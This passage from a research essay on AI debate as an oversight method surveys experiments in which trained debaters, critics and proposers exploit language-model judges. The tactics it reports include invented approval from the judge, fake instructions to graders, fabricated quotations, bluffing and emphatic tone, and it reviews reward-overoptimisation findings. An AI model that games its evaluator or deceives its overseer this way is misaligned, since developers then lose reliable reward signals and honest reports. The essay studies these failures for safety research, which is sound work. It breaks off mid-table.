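The variable d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes, and both differ between the two methods. Under best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger imitations, and imitations trained on more comparisons, allowed higher true scores. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model showed almost the same gap between measured and true score as a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

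The divergence under best-of-N depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. It is about 1.8 for the 16 samples that Khan and colleagues used, 5.9 for 1,000 samples, and about 10 for 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues used to test their curve. A debater that looks honest under best-of-16 has undergone very mild selection and may look different after a long training run.

Noise in the judge's score is not enough to explain the fall in true quality. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, selection favours both in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues show that when quality is normally distributed and the noise is well behaved, the true score rises more slowly than the measured one but never falls. A fall requires something else, such as extreme errors in the judge's score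 or a feature that raises the score while lowering quality. For example, in a debate with a word limit, a debater who uses words to sound confident has fewer left for evidence.

DPO-style training, which needs no separate reward model, produces the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted its results well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

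More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. If data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to roughly its fourth power. They compare optimisation to choosing the best of many random draws with the help of noisy comparisons. The analogy suits debate training well, but the formula can't say how long to train against a general-purpose judge, which has no corresponding M.

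Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem using language-model judges that checked answers against a list of criteria. They looked only at criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for. In medical training with a weak judge, a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejected about 39% of this new credit early on and about 64% by the end. So later in training, the model learned more about the judge's errors and less about medicine.

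### Which flaw a model finds first

A judge usually has many flaws, and most of them never become a debater's habits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting model produces it, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on it. Each of their training steps used 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly rewards half the time would earn about five rewards per step at the start. One that appears in only 0.3% of responses and that the judge wrongly rewards 90% of the time would earn about 0.7.

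Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They chose 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier researchers had used to fool such judges, including bare symbols, unsupported claims of correctness, and fake instructions to the grader. Unprompted, the model produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added them to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between patterns to separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of the judge's weakness to it.

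The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without seeding. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to spread had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting rate in only 2. A stricter test used just two seeded patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different winners. The pattern with higher exposure won in all six of those runs.

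A test that measures only what a judge will accept can miss the flaw that a debater learns to exploit. But exposure at the start of training predicts only the debater's first habit. In six runs, a second habit developed later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the model solved 17% of the time before training, compared with 76% for the easy ones. The training method was GRPO. In a group of eight responses where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response receives the advantage

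$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one response in eight, that response has an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones, so a successful trick earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. The judges were equally easy to fool on both, accepting 14.7% of the worthless patterns on each.

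Easy problems also offer a stronger defence against tricks that exploit the judge. Training reinforces a trick only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's average response. A trick that works half the time would beat the average on hard problems but fall below it on easy ones, where training would suppress it. This could be a problem for debate, which is meant for hard questions.

The judges in this experiment were mathematics verifiers that held a reference answer, and no debate took place. The researchers also had to plant the tricks, whereas ordinary samples already differ in length and tone. A debater is therefore likely to encounter a judge's biases about length and tone from the first step of training, even if each adds only a little to the reward.

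Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied milder habits by adding a known bias to a judge. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for one of four features: a particular set of words, a fixed format, a tone of blessing, or explicit self-praise. They tested each feature on instruction-following and on medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It never did in the other two, and Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was too rare there for the model to discover in time.

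The habit appeared soonest when the feature was already more common in good answers. In two runs, the odds of the feature were slightly higher in good answers than in poor ones, and exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. In another two, the odds were only a little over half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and exploitation began at steps 460 and 478. The worked example assumes that the feature is independent of answer quality, so it can understate the danger. If capable answers also tend to sound confident, training reinforces confidence along with capability, and the judge's extra credit for tone reinforces it further.

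These habits can leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, a medical test, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training. When the researchers instead trained it without the added bias, it scored 47.4.

### What an opponent changes

None of these models faced an opponent. Xu and colleagues' formula for pairwise comparisons bases the verdict on the difference between the two texts, so a trick that both sides use equally has no effect on the verdict. If both debaters are emphatic, the better case should win as often as if both were plain.

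Each debater still has a reason to use emphasis. Suppose that the cases are equally good and that emphasis adds 0.8 to the total inside the formula's brackets. An emphatic debater then beats a plain one 69% of the time. Against an emphatic opponent, emphasis raises a debater's chance of winning from 31% to 50%. Emphasis helps whatever the opponent does, so training pushes both sides towards it. The verdicts may be no less accurate as a result, but the model learns a habit that will show whenever it argues alone.

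A preliminary test by Kenton and colleagues suggests that comparison without criticism gives little protection against reward hacking. They showed the judge two solutions by the same model, neither of which criticized the other, and rewarded the one it preferred. Although both solutions could have used the same tricks, this led to faster reward hacking than scoring one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

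An opponent could lower the reward for a trick by exposing it, which is a stronger defence than copying it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* offers indirect evidence. When only one side of a debate used a rhetorical device such as jargon or padding, human verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side. The experimenters reused the opponent's rebuttal from the plain version of the debate, so it never addressed the device. The 8.6 points are therefore best read as the effect of an unchallenged trick.

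The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using the device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. An opponent might make more judges notice the device by pointing it out, although the 88 may simply have been more careful readers. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a debater might find the equivalent of a software bug in its judge, in which case an accurate warning from the opponent might change nothing. It also notes that if the reward is not zero-sum, the debaters may gain by keeping quiet about each other's tricks.

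Tricks also fail to cancel out when one side proposes an answer and the other criticizes it. The proposer gains when the judge accepts a wrong answer and the critic gains when the judge rejects a right one, and there is no reason to expect these errors to be equally easy to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit for the critic, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards length. Even if each side won half the debates, the judge could still be exploitable, because the proposer could be winning some debates through wrong acceptances and the critic others through wrong rejections.

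### Length, tone, order and style

Of the four biases, a preference for length is the easiest for a debater to exploit and for a designer to restrict. In assigned-side debate, giving both sides the same word limit leaves neither much to gain from padding. A shared limit doesn't balance a proposer against a critic in the same way, because a long critique may suggest that the solution has many faults, while a long solution gives the critic more to attack.

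A word limit does little about tone, because tone takes hardly any extra words. Under a 150-word limit, the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment turned to bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy held steady. The effects of tone should cancel fairly well between two debaters with the same job. Between a proposer and a critic, how well they cancel depends on whether the judge credits confidence in a solution as much as confidence in an objection.

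A debater can't choose when it speaks. A fixed bonus for speaking last gives it nothing to learn directly, because training compares versions of the same speech in the same speaking position. The bonus raises the reward for every version equally, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. If the bonus is so large that every version wins, the reward stops varying and the debater stops learning.

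Speaking last does create an opportunity, though. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always picked one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last. The researchers suggest that the last speaker can refute the others without facing a reply. A debater in that position could learn to save its boldest claims for the end. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, GPT-3.5 showed a similar preference for the side that concludes a debate. Speaking order may not fully explain every case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of models gave the opposition 71.7% of the wins in 60 debates on supposedly balanced topics, and the researchers could not explain why.

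A judge's preference for its own style has a fixed part and a learnable part. The fixed part is the similarity between models of the same family, which cancels out in self-play because both debaters share it. The learnable part is wording, which varies from sample to sample. If judges favour text that they find predictable, as the perplexity explanation holds, training would select the more predictable wording, and the debater would gradually come to write like its judge even if they came from different model families. This is a prediction from the selection argument, and no debate experiment supports it yet.

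## What did debaters assigned to opposite sides learn?

The early experiments on training debaters assigned them to opposite sides of questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Researchers can use the answer key to check whether debaters that win more often also lead the judge to the right answer more often. They did in the main 2024 experiments, but that result doesn't show what the debaters had learned to do.

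The first training attempt was less encouraging. In a progress update published by Anthropic (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan described using reinforcement learning to train Claude for debates with one speech per side. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this training did not make the judge significantly more accurate. The debaters may have learned to exploit the judge, or they may not have improved enough to affect its accuracy.

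### Selecting the most persuasive speeches

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo, and varied their skill mainly through best-of-N. In a tournament, they gave each debater one rating for defending the right answer and another for defending the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters.

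Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's tournament rating. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters and best-of-16, the model judge reached 76%, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges went from 60% to 88%.

In consultancy, by contrast, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones as N increased, and judge accuracy fell. The model judge was only 54% accurate with best-of-16 consultants. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve arguments for the wrong side. Debaters built from the same models had the same room for improvement, so the difference between debate and consultancy probably came from having an opponent.

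The truthful side's advantage may also come partly from the models' reluctance to lie, which developers train into them, rather than from any difficulty in lying well. Debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded, and Khan and colleagues had to adjust their prompts to reduce this. This reluctance doesn't easily explain why the advantage grew with skill, since choosing the most persuasive of 16 speeches should filter out concessions. But Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not work as well with models inclined to deceive.

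### Why verified quotations help the truthful side

In these experiments, a program compares each quotation with the story and tells the judge whether the words appear there. A debater with the wrong answer can quote selectively, but if it invents a passage, the judge sees that the quotation failed the check. The right answer should also have more passages to support it, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

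These quotations matter more because the judge can't see the story. It can't check a debater's summary of the plot, so it has good reason to trust only the verified quotations in a speech. It also depends on the debaters to find the relevant passages. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was a weak case from the truthful debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

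Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by having GPT-4-Turbo debate with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side on balance. The researchers kept both in the main experiment because that format is more natural for human readers.

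Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make up quotations. Selecting for persuasion on this task therefore favoured quoting verified text, which also helped the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

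### Training debaters through self-play

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. They fine-tuned a long-context version of Llama 3 8B on 2,574 debate speeches, about a fifth from human debaters and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo. They then ran two rounds of their variant of DPO, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches the model had produced while debating itself. The reward did not use the answer key.

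Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after fine-tuning it on human verdicts from 1,611 debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. They wanted a judge harder for a consultant to exploit, so their results may be more favourable than they would be with an off-the-shelf judge.

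They tested the debaters on 433 questions. The model with only supervised fine-tuning had a 31% win rate against the average debater in the sample, which included checkpoints from different stages of training. The fully trained model's win rate was 67%. When these two models debated each other, the fully trained one won 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on both easier and harder questions, but the judge was still right in only about 77% of debates overall.

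Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted 36% of their claims before DPO and 52% afterwards, with no matching gain in accuracy. (Elsewhere in the paper, Arnesen and colleagues give the second figure as 50%.) Because consultants defend the right answer half the time, these two measures reveal roughly what changed. If the judge accepts a share R of right claims and a share W of wrong ones, then

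$$\text{success} = \frac{R + W}{2} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{R + (1 - W)}{2}$$

Suppose that accuracy stayed at 68%, its average over all the consultants. The judge's acceptance rate must then have stayed 36 points higher for right claims than for wrong ones. At a success rate of 36%, the judge would have accepted 54% of right claims and 18% of wrong ones. At 52%, it would have accepted 70% of right claims and 34% of wrong ones. By this estimate, the false-positive rate nearly doubled.

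Training made the consultants more convincing without making them more useful to the judge, but this does not prove that they learned to exploit it. The judge accepted only 36% of the untrained consultants' claims when half were right, so it was too sceptical. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that these consultants' speeches were weaker than those the judge had learned from, or simply unfamiliar. Some of the rise in acceptance may be a correction of that scepticism.

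### Evidence, repetition and other judges

Arnesen and colleagues found that fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than debaters with only supervised fine-tuning. Full training had the opposite effect on consultants, who quoted 70% less, although this result was barely significant. Consultants also became more repetitive. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first, even though the prompt asked for new material.

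They then gave the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge not specially trained for debates. If a debater had learned a trick that worked only on the training judge, the debater's success should not carry over to GPT-4o. Across debaters from different stages of training, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98. For consultants it was only 0.51, which suggests that some of their gains came from features that appealed specifically to the training judge.

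The high correlation for debaters is good evidence that they didn't learn tricks that work on only one judge, but much weaker evidence that they didn't exploit biases both judges share. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are closely related, and many other language models also favour an authoritative tone or apparent substance. A debater that had learned to exploit such a preference could do well with both judges.

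The rise in quoted words may also partly reflect padding. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print in full, a trained debater ended both of its speeches with a long quotation about the main character's anger at a broken lift, which had little to do with the question. Verification confirms only that quoted words are in the story, not that they are relevant. The other debater falsely claimed that one of its opponent's quotations was not in the story, then used the same quotation itself. This single debate shows that padding and false accusations still occurred after training, but not how common they were.

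Arnesen and colleagues also found little sign that the judge benefited from reading debaters' replies to each other. Its accuracy was 75% when it read side by side the speeches of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, close to the 77% for debate. It also judged debates with one speech per side, which gave debaters no chance to reply, as accurately as debates with two.

The debates with one speech per side provide the clearest evidence that an opponent matters during training. In this format, a debate looks the same as two consultancies side by side, so any difference in judge accuracy must come from how the models learned to write their speeches. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debate-trained model than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

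That result contrasts with the preliminary test by Kenton and colleagues, in which rewarding whichever of two solutions the judge preferred led to faster reward hacking. A difference in set-up may explain this. When debaters are assigned opposite sides, one of the two answers is always right, and verified quotations give the judge a fairly reliable way to compare them. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can both be wrong, in which case the judge can compare only their presentation and plausibility.

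### Can a cheap trick raise judge accuracy?

Arnesen and colleagues give a general reason to think their debaters learned to argue better. If a trick such as repetition or an unsupported claim is equally persuasive for true and false answers, rewarding it should not make the judge more accurate, so a rise in accuracy must come from something that helps the truthful side more.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that a judge gets 75 of 100 debates right. The debaters then learn a trick that sometimes succeeds for only one of them. In 20 of the debates, the trick alone decides the verdict, and it favours the correct and incorrect sides equally often. The judge now gets 10 of those 20 right instead of 15, so its overall accuracy falls to 70%. If both sides always used the trick equally well, its effects would cancel out and accuracy would stay at 75%, so the trick doesn't raise accuracy in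 either case.

But debaters can learn a trick and a useful skill at the same time. Suppose they also learn to choose better quotations, and the judge gets 69 of the 80 debates that the trick doesn't decide right, up from 60. With the 10 it gets right among the other 20, its total is now 79 out of 100. Accuracy has risen by 4 points, as it did in the real experiment, even though the trick decides a fifth of the debates. A net gain shows that the debaters learned something useful, but we can't infer from it how many verdicts they won by exploiting the judge.

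The argument also assumes that the trick works equally well for both sides. If a judge favours whichever speech quotes more words, relevant or not, and the truthful side can find more to quote, judge accuracy will rise because the debaters are exploiting that bias. The gain could disappear on a task where the wrong side has just as much to quote. The padding in the printed debate suggests this may have happened, although better use of evidence probably explains some of the improvement too.

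To measure exploitation directly, experimenters would have to remove a suspected trick from the speeches without changing the argument, then rerun the judge. They could then count how many verdicts changed, and in which direction. The checks on evidence, repetition and transfer give only indirect evidence of exploitation.

### When deceptive strategies compete

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, had debaters compete using different kinds of persuasion. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and changed the debaters' instructions instead of their weights. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they discarded the less successful half of each family and had a language model write new variants of the rest. They repeated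 this for 20 generations. In one family, which served as a control, they kept the worst instructions instead.

In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, rational argument led for most of the experiment, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. By then, the deceptive instructions that Reedi and colleagues print had converged on claims of exceptional expertise and wide agreement among experts. Many language-model judges are known to favour such appeals to authority. The judge had to decide only which side seemed right, and its instructions did not mention verified quotations, so debaters may have got away with unsupported claims more easily than in the 2024 experiments.

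More persuasive strategies nevertheless tended to produce higher judge accuracy. In a run with 10 questions, the correlation between a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.89. The deliberately bad strategies may have inflated this figure, because a strategy that produces incoherent speeches will lose debates and give the judge little information. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about the highest-rated strategies, where deception competed with rational argument.

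Reedi and colleagues also evolved strategies that earned a reward when the judge reached the right answer. These often did better on the training questions than strategies rewarded for persuasion, but their advantage tended to shrink or disappear on new questions. Their performance dropped by up to 13.9 percentage points more, with the largest gap coming from the smallest model with only three training questions. With 100 questions, the gap for that model was about 0.6 points, and for the 32-billion-parameter model the strategies rewarded for truth dropped less. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion can be a useful objective but shouldn't be the only one, because it can reward deception.

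### When debaters argue against their own beliefs

Assigning a model the wrong answer doesn't necessarily make it lie, because it may think the answer is right. When Arnesen and colleagues let the model with only supervised fine-tuning pick a side, it chose the right answer 66% of the time. Judge accuracy in debate was 82.5% on those questions and 65.7% on the rest, where the model chose the wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues treat the model's choice as a measure of difficulty, and harder questions may be enough to explain the gap. But a debater may also make a better case for a wrong answer that it thinks is right.

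Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this question using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views several times, and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer. The models then debated the remaining 145 questions without further training, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

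All four models were more persuasive when they defended a position they had previously endorsed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain this result. In debates with simultaneous speeches, the judge chose the same position on a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was defending it. If the judge and the debaters tended to share opinions, a debater would win more often with its preferred position even if its arguments were no better.

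A separate comparison makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-5-chat compared arguments a model had written for its preferred position with arguments the same model had written against that position. It rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence. Those arguments tended to lose the debates, so it is hard to attribute the wins simply to better argument, although GPT-5-chat may have had biases of its own, such as a preference for elaborate arguments.

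When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views opposed a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without such a description, it rarely abandoned its own position. The models switched sides without any debate training, so training that rewards agreement with the judge would have plenty of examples of this behavior to reinforce.

Speaking order also had a strong effect. When one debater could read the other's speech before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings by more than chance would explain. Carro and colleagues suggest measuring both the judge's and the debaters' beliefs before a debate. This would help show whether a debater changed the judge's mind or defended what the judge already believed.

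## What do proposers and critics learn under reinforcement learning?

In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer chooses its own answer, so training can change the answer as well as the argument for it. In most settings across three experiments from 2026, proposers that faced a critic answered correctly more often than proposers that the judge scored without one. But the critics often learned to exploit the judge, and the harm this did varied between experiments.

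### Training without a critic

Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They trained on half the problems and kept the other half for validation. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

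Their baseline was a proposer without a critic. Its accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), their measure of reward hacking, also fell steadily.

The proposer learned to add comments to its solutions in which the judge or the critic seemed to approve of the answer. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in a more authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's weights never changed, but its visible evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

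In one of the printed examples, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The correct answer is 704, which includes cases where the secretary has already typed letter 9 or where it arrives later in the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first, and so got 128. In its solution, the proposer repeated its conclusion many times and invented approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge restated the same faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

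The judge's instructions were to ignore persuasive language. They also mentioned an absent critic who would win if the answer was wrong, which may have made the invented approval seem relevant. This trick resembles an appeal to authority, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual four biases.

Kenton and colleagues then repeated the training with a random fifth of the problems. When rewards came from the answer key, the model improved faster on its training problems but did worse on new ones. When rewards came from the judge, the gap between its performance on training problems and new ones widened much less. They conclude that tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors on many of them. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore teach the model a habit that it uses on all the others.

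### What a critic added

With a critic, the proposer's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The table compares peak accuracy on validation problems. It also includes a run whose reward came from the answer key, which serves as an approximate upper limit for the other two runs.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Low end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
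| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the run rewarded using the answer key. That percentage is uncertain, partly because only one run used the key. If that run's true peak were at the low end of the interval, the same two-point gain would close about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

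They consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell in the baseline but levelled off in the debate runs, and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Comparing peaks favours the baseline, because developers would need an answer key to know when to stop training. Without one, they could easily train past the peak and end up with a worse model.

Slower training confounds the comparison because it could delay reward hacking by itself. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. They do not report a baseline at the reduced rate. But delay alone doesn't explain why debate reached a higher peak. The researchers also matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training, and found that the proposer improved until about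 40% of the way through and the critic until about 25%. The debaters had apparently stopped improving, so the stable accuracy was probably not just an early stage of a slower decline.

Other changes to the training did not help. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded whichever of two solutions the judge preferred, reward hacking sped up, though this was a preliminary test with no separate validation problems. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster. In other preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

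### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, because the reward had overridden even an instruction that the critic's primary duty was to the truth.

The critic developed two main strategies. One was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

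Kenton and colleagues give an example of a fair criticism and an example of a bad one. In the first, the proposer had to minimise an expression and gave its value at a point the variables could not reach. The critic identified this error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. In the second, the critic criticised a correct solution for how it handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra, found that the proposer had handled the case properly, and accepted the solution.

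These results depend on the word limit. The researchers told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

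Training dynamics and peak accuracy were similar under all three word limits, so the exact limit seems not to matter much within that range. But a limit that prevents padding can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. The critic's private reasoning has no length limit, but the judge sees only the short critique. The successful runs therefore show that a restricted form of debate can work on problems where a critic can usually describe an error briefly.

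### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues also trained debaters against a weaker version of the judge. They switched off its reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The baseline proposer exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, but the judge's verdicts were much less reliable than in the main experiment.

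Against the weakened judge, which was easily swayed, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes rather than the mathematics.

The researchers then let the proposer reply to the critic, under the same kind of word limit. This made the judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy to near its level in the two-turn debate with the standard judge. The proposer could now correct a false quotation, for example, before the judge decided. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from the extra turn.

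The proposer, like the critic, had learned crude persuasion. Its replies used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did in the two-turn debates, and these tactics did less damage when each debater could answer the other.

### Honest proposals and honest critiques

Developers keep only the proposer's first answer, so a debate can produce correct answers while teaching the critic to lie. Kenton and colleagues tested each role separately by giving the players dishonest instructions.

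In one set of runs, the researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It complied at first, sometimes so clumsily that the solution mentioned the instruction. As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary instructions. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has only been told to.

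Another set of runs used the weakened judge and a critic instructed to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not stop this. The judge accepted many of these critiques, so its verdicts became less reliable. Yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did when the critic had ordinary instructions.

Training corrected the dishonest proposer but not the dishonest critic because a proposer can nearly always improve its chances of winning by finding the right answer, while a critic faced with a correct solution can win only if the judge makes a mistake. The reward therefore gives that critic no reason to be honest.

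Kenton and colleagues accept this asymmetry, but they admit in their blog post that the critic fell short of the motivated advocate they had hoped for. It pointed out real mistakes when there were any, but also demanded a particular verdict and called flaws catastrophic or irrefutable.

The proposer and critic share weights, so the model that developers keep as a proposer has also learned to bluff as a critic. Discarding the critic's speeches doesn't undo that learning, and using separate weights for the two roles would double the memory needed for weights. The blog post's main argument for debate is that rewarding bad behavior in one setting could make a model misbehave more generally. If so, rewarding a critic for invented quotations could have the same effect, though the experiment did not test for this.

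Even for the proposer, the experiment measured correct final answers rather than honesty. After training with a critic, the proposer no longer used the baseline's tricks, such as speaking for the judge, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. It could also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which the accuracy figure would not capture.

### Paying the critic for the truth

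If the reward gives the critic no reason to be honest, one alternative is to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this separately, using the answer key in the reward. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, which now had to support correct solutions and oppose wrong ones.

Progress was slow, even though the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well in a parallel run that rewarded it only for doing so. The critic seems to have had difficulty persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too closely to its initial assessment.

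The judge's task may contribute to the problem, because the judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. The answer could still be right after a critic exposes a faulty step, so the judge may have to work it out itself. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by reducing a dispute to something small enough to check.

This test helps explain the ordinary critic's tricks. The model could recognise many wrong solutions but had trouble turning that knowledge into verdicts. Emphasis and bluffing were probably easier to learn, especially with a weak judge.

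### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer's accuracy rose while exploitation of the judge grew worse. The debaters, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, debated the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

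The experiment had two debate formats. In the shorter one, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied again. The critic spoke last in both formats. Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, proposers trained in either debate format finished with accuracy between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

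In the longer format, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions more often. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. It would agree in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then reverse its position in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

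The researchers also ran the experiment with the debaters' own model as the judge. At the start, this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, and the training methods no longer differed clearly in accuracy. This judge also came to reject more correct solutions, though more gradually. The researchers attribute this more to the rules than to the judge, because the critic was rewarded when a solution was rejected, whether or not it was correct, and always spoke last.

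A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 solutions are right and the critic becomes more aggressive during training.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
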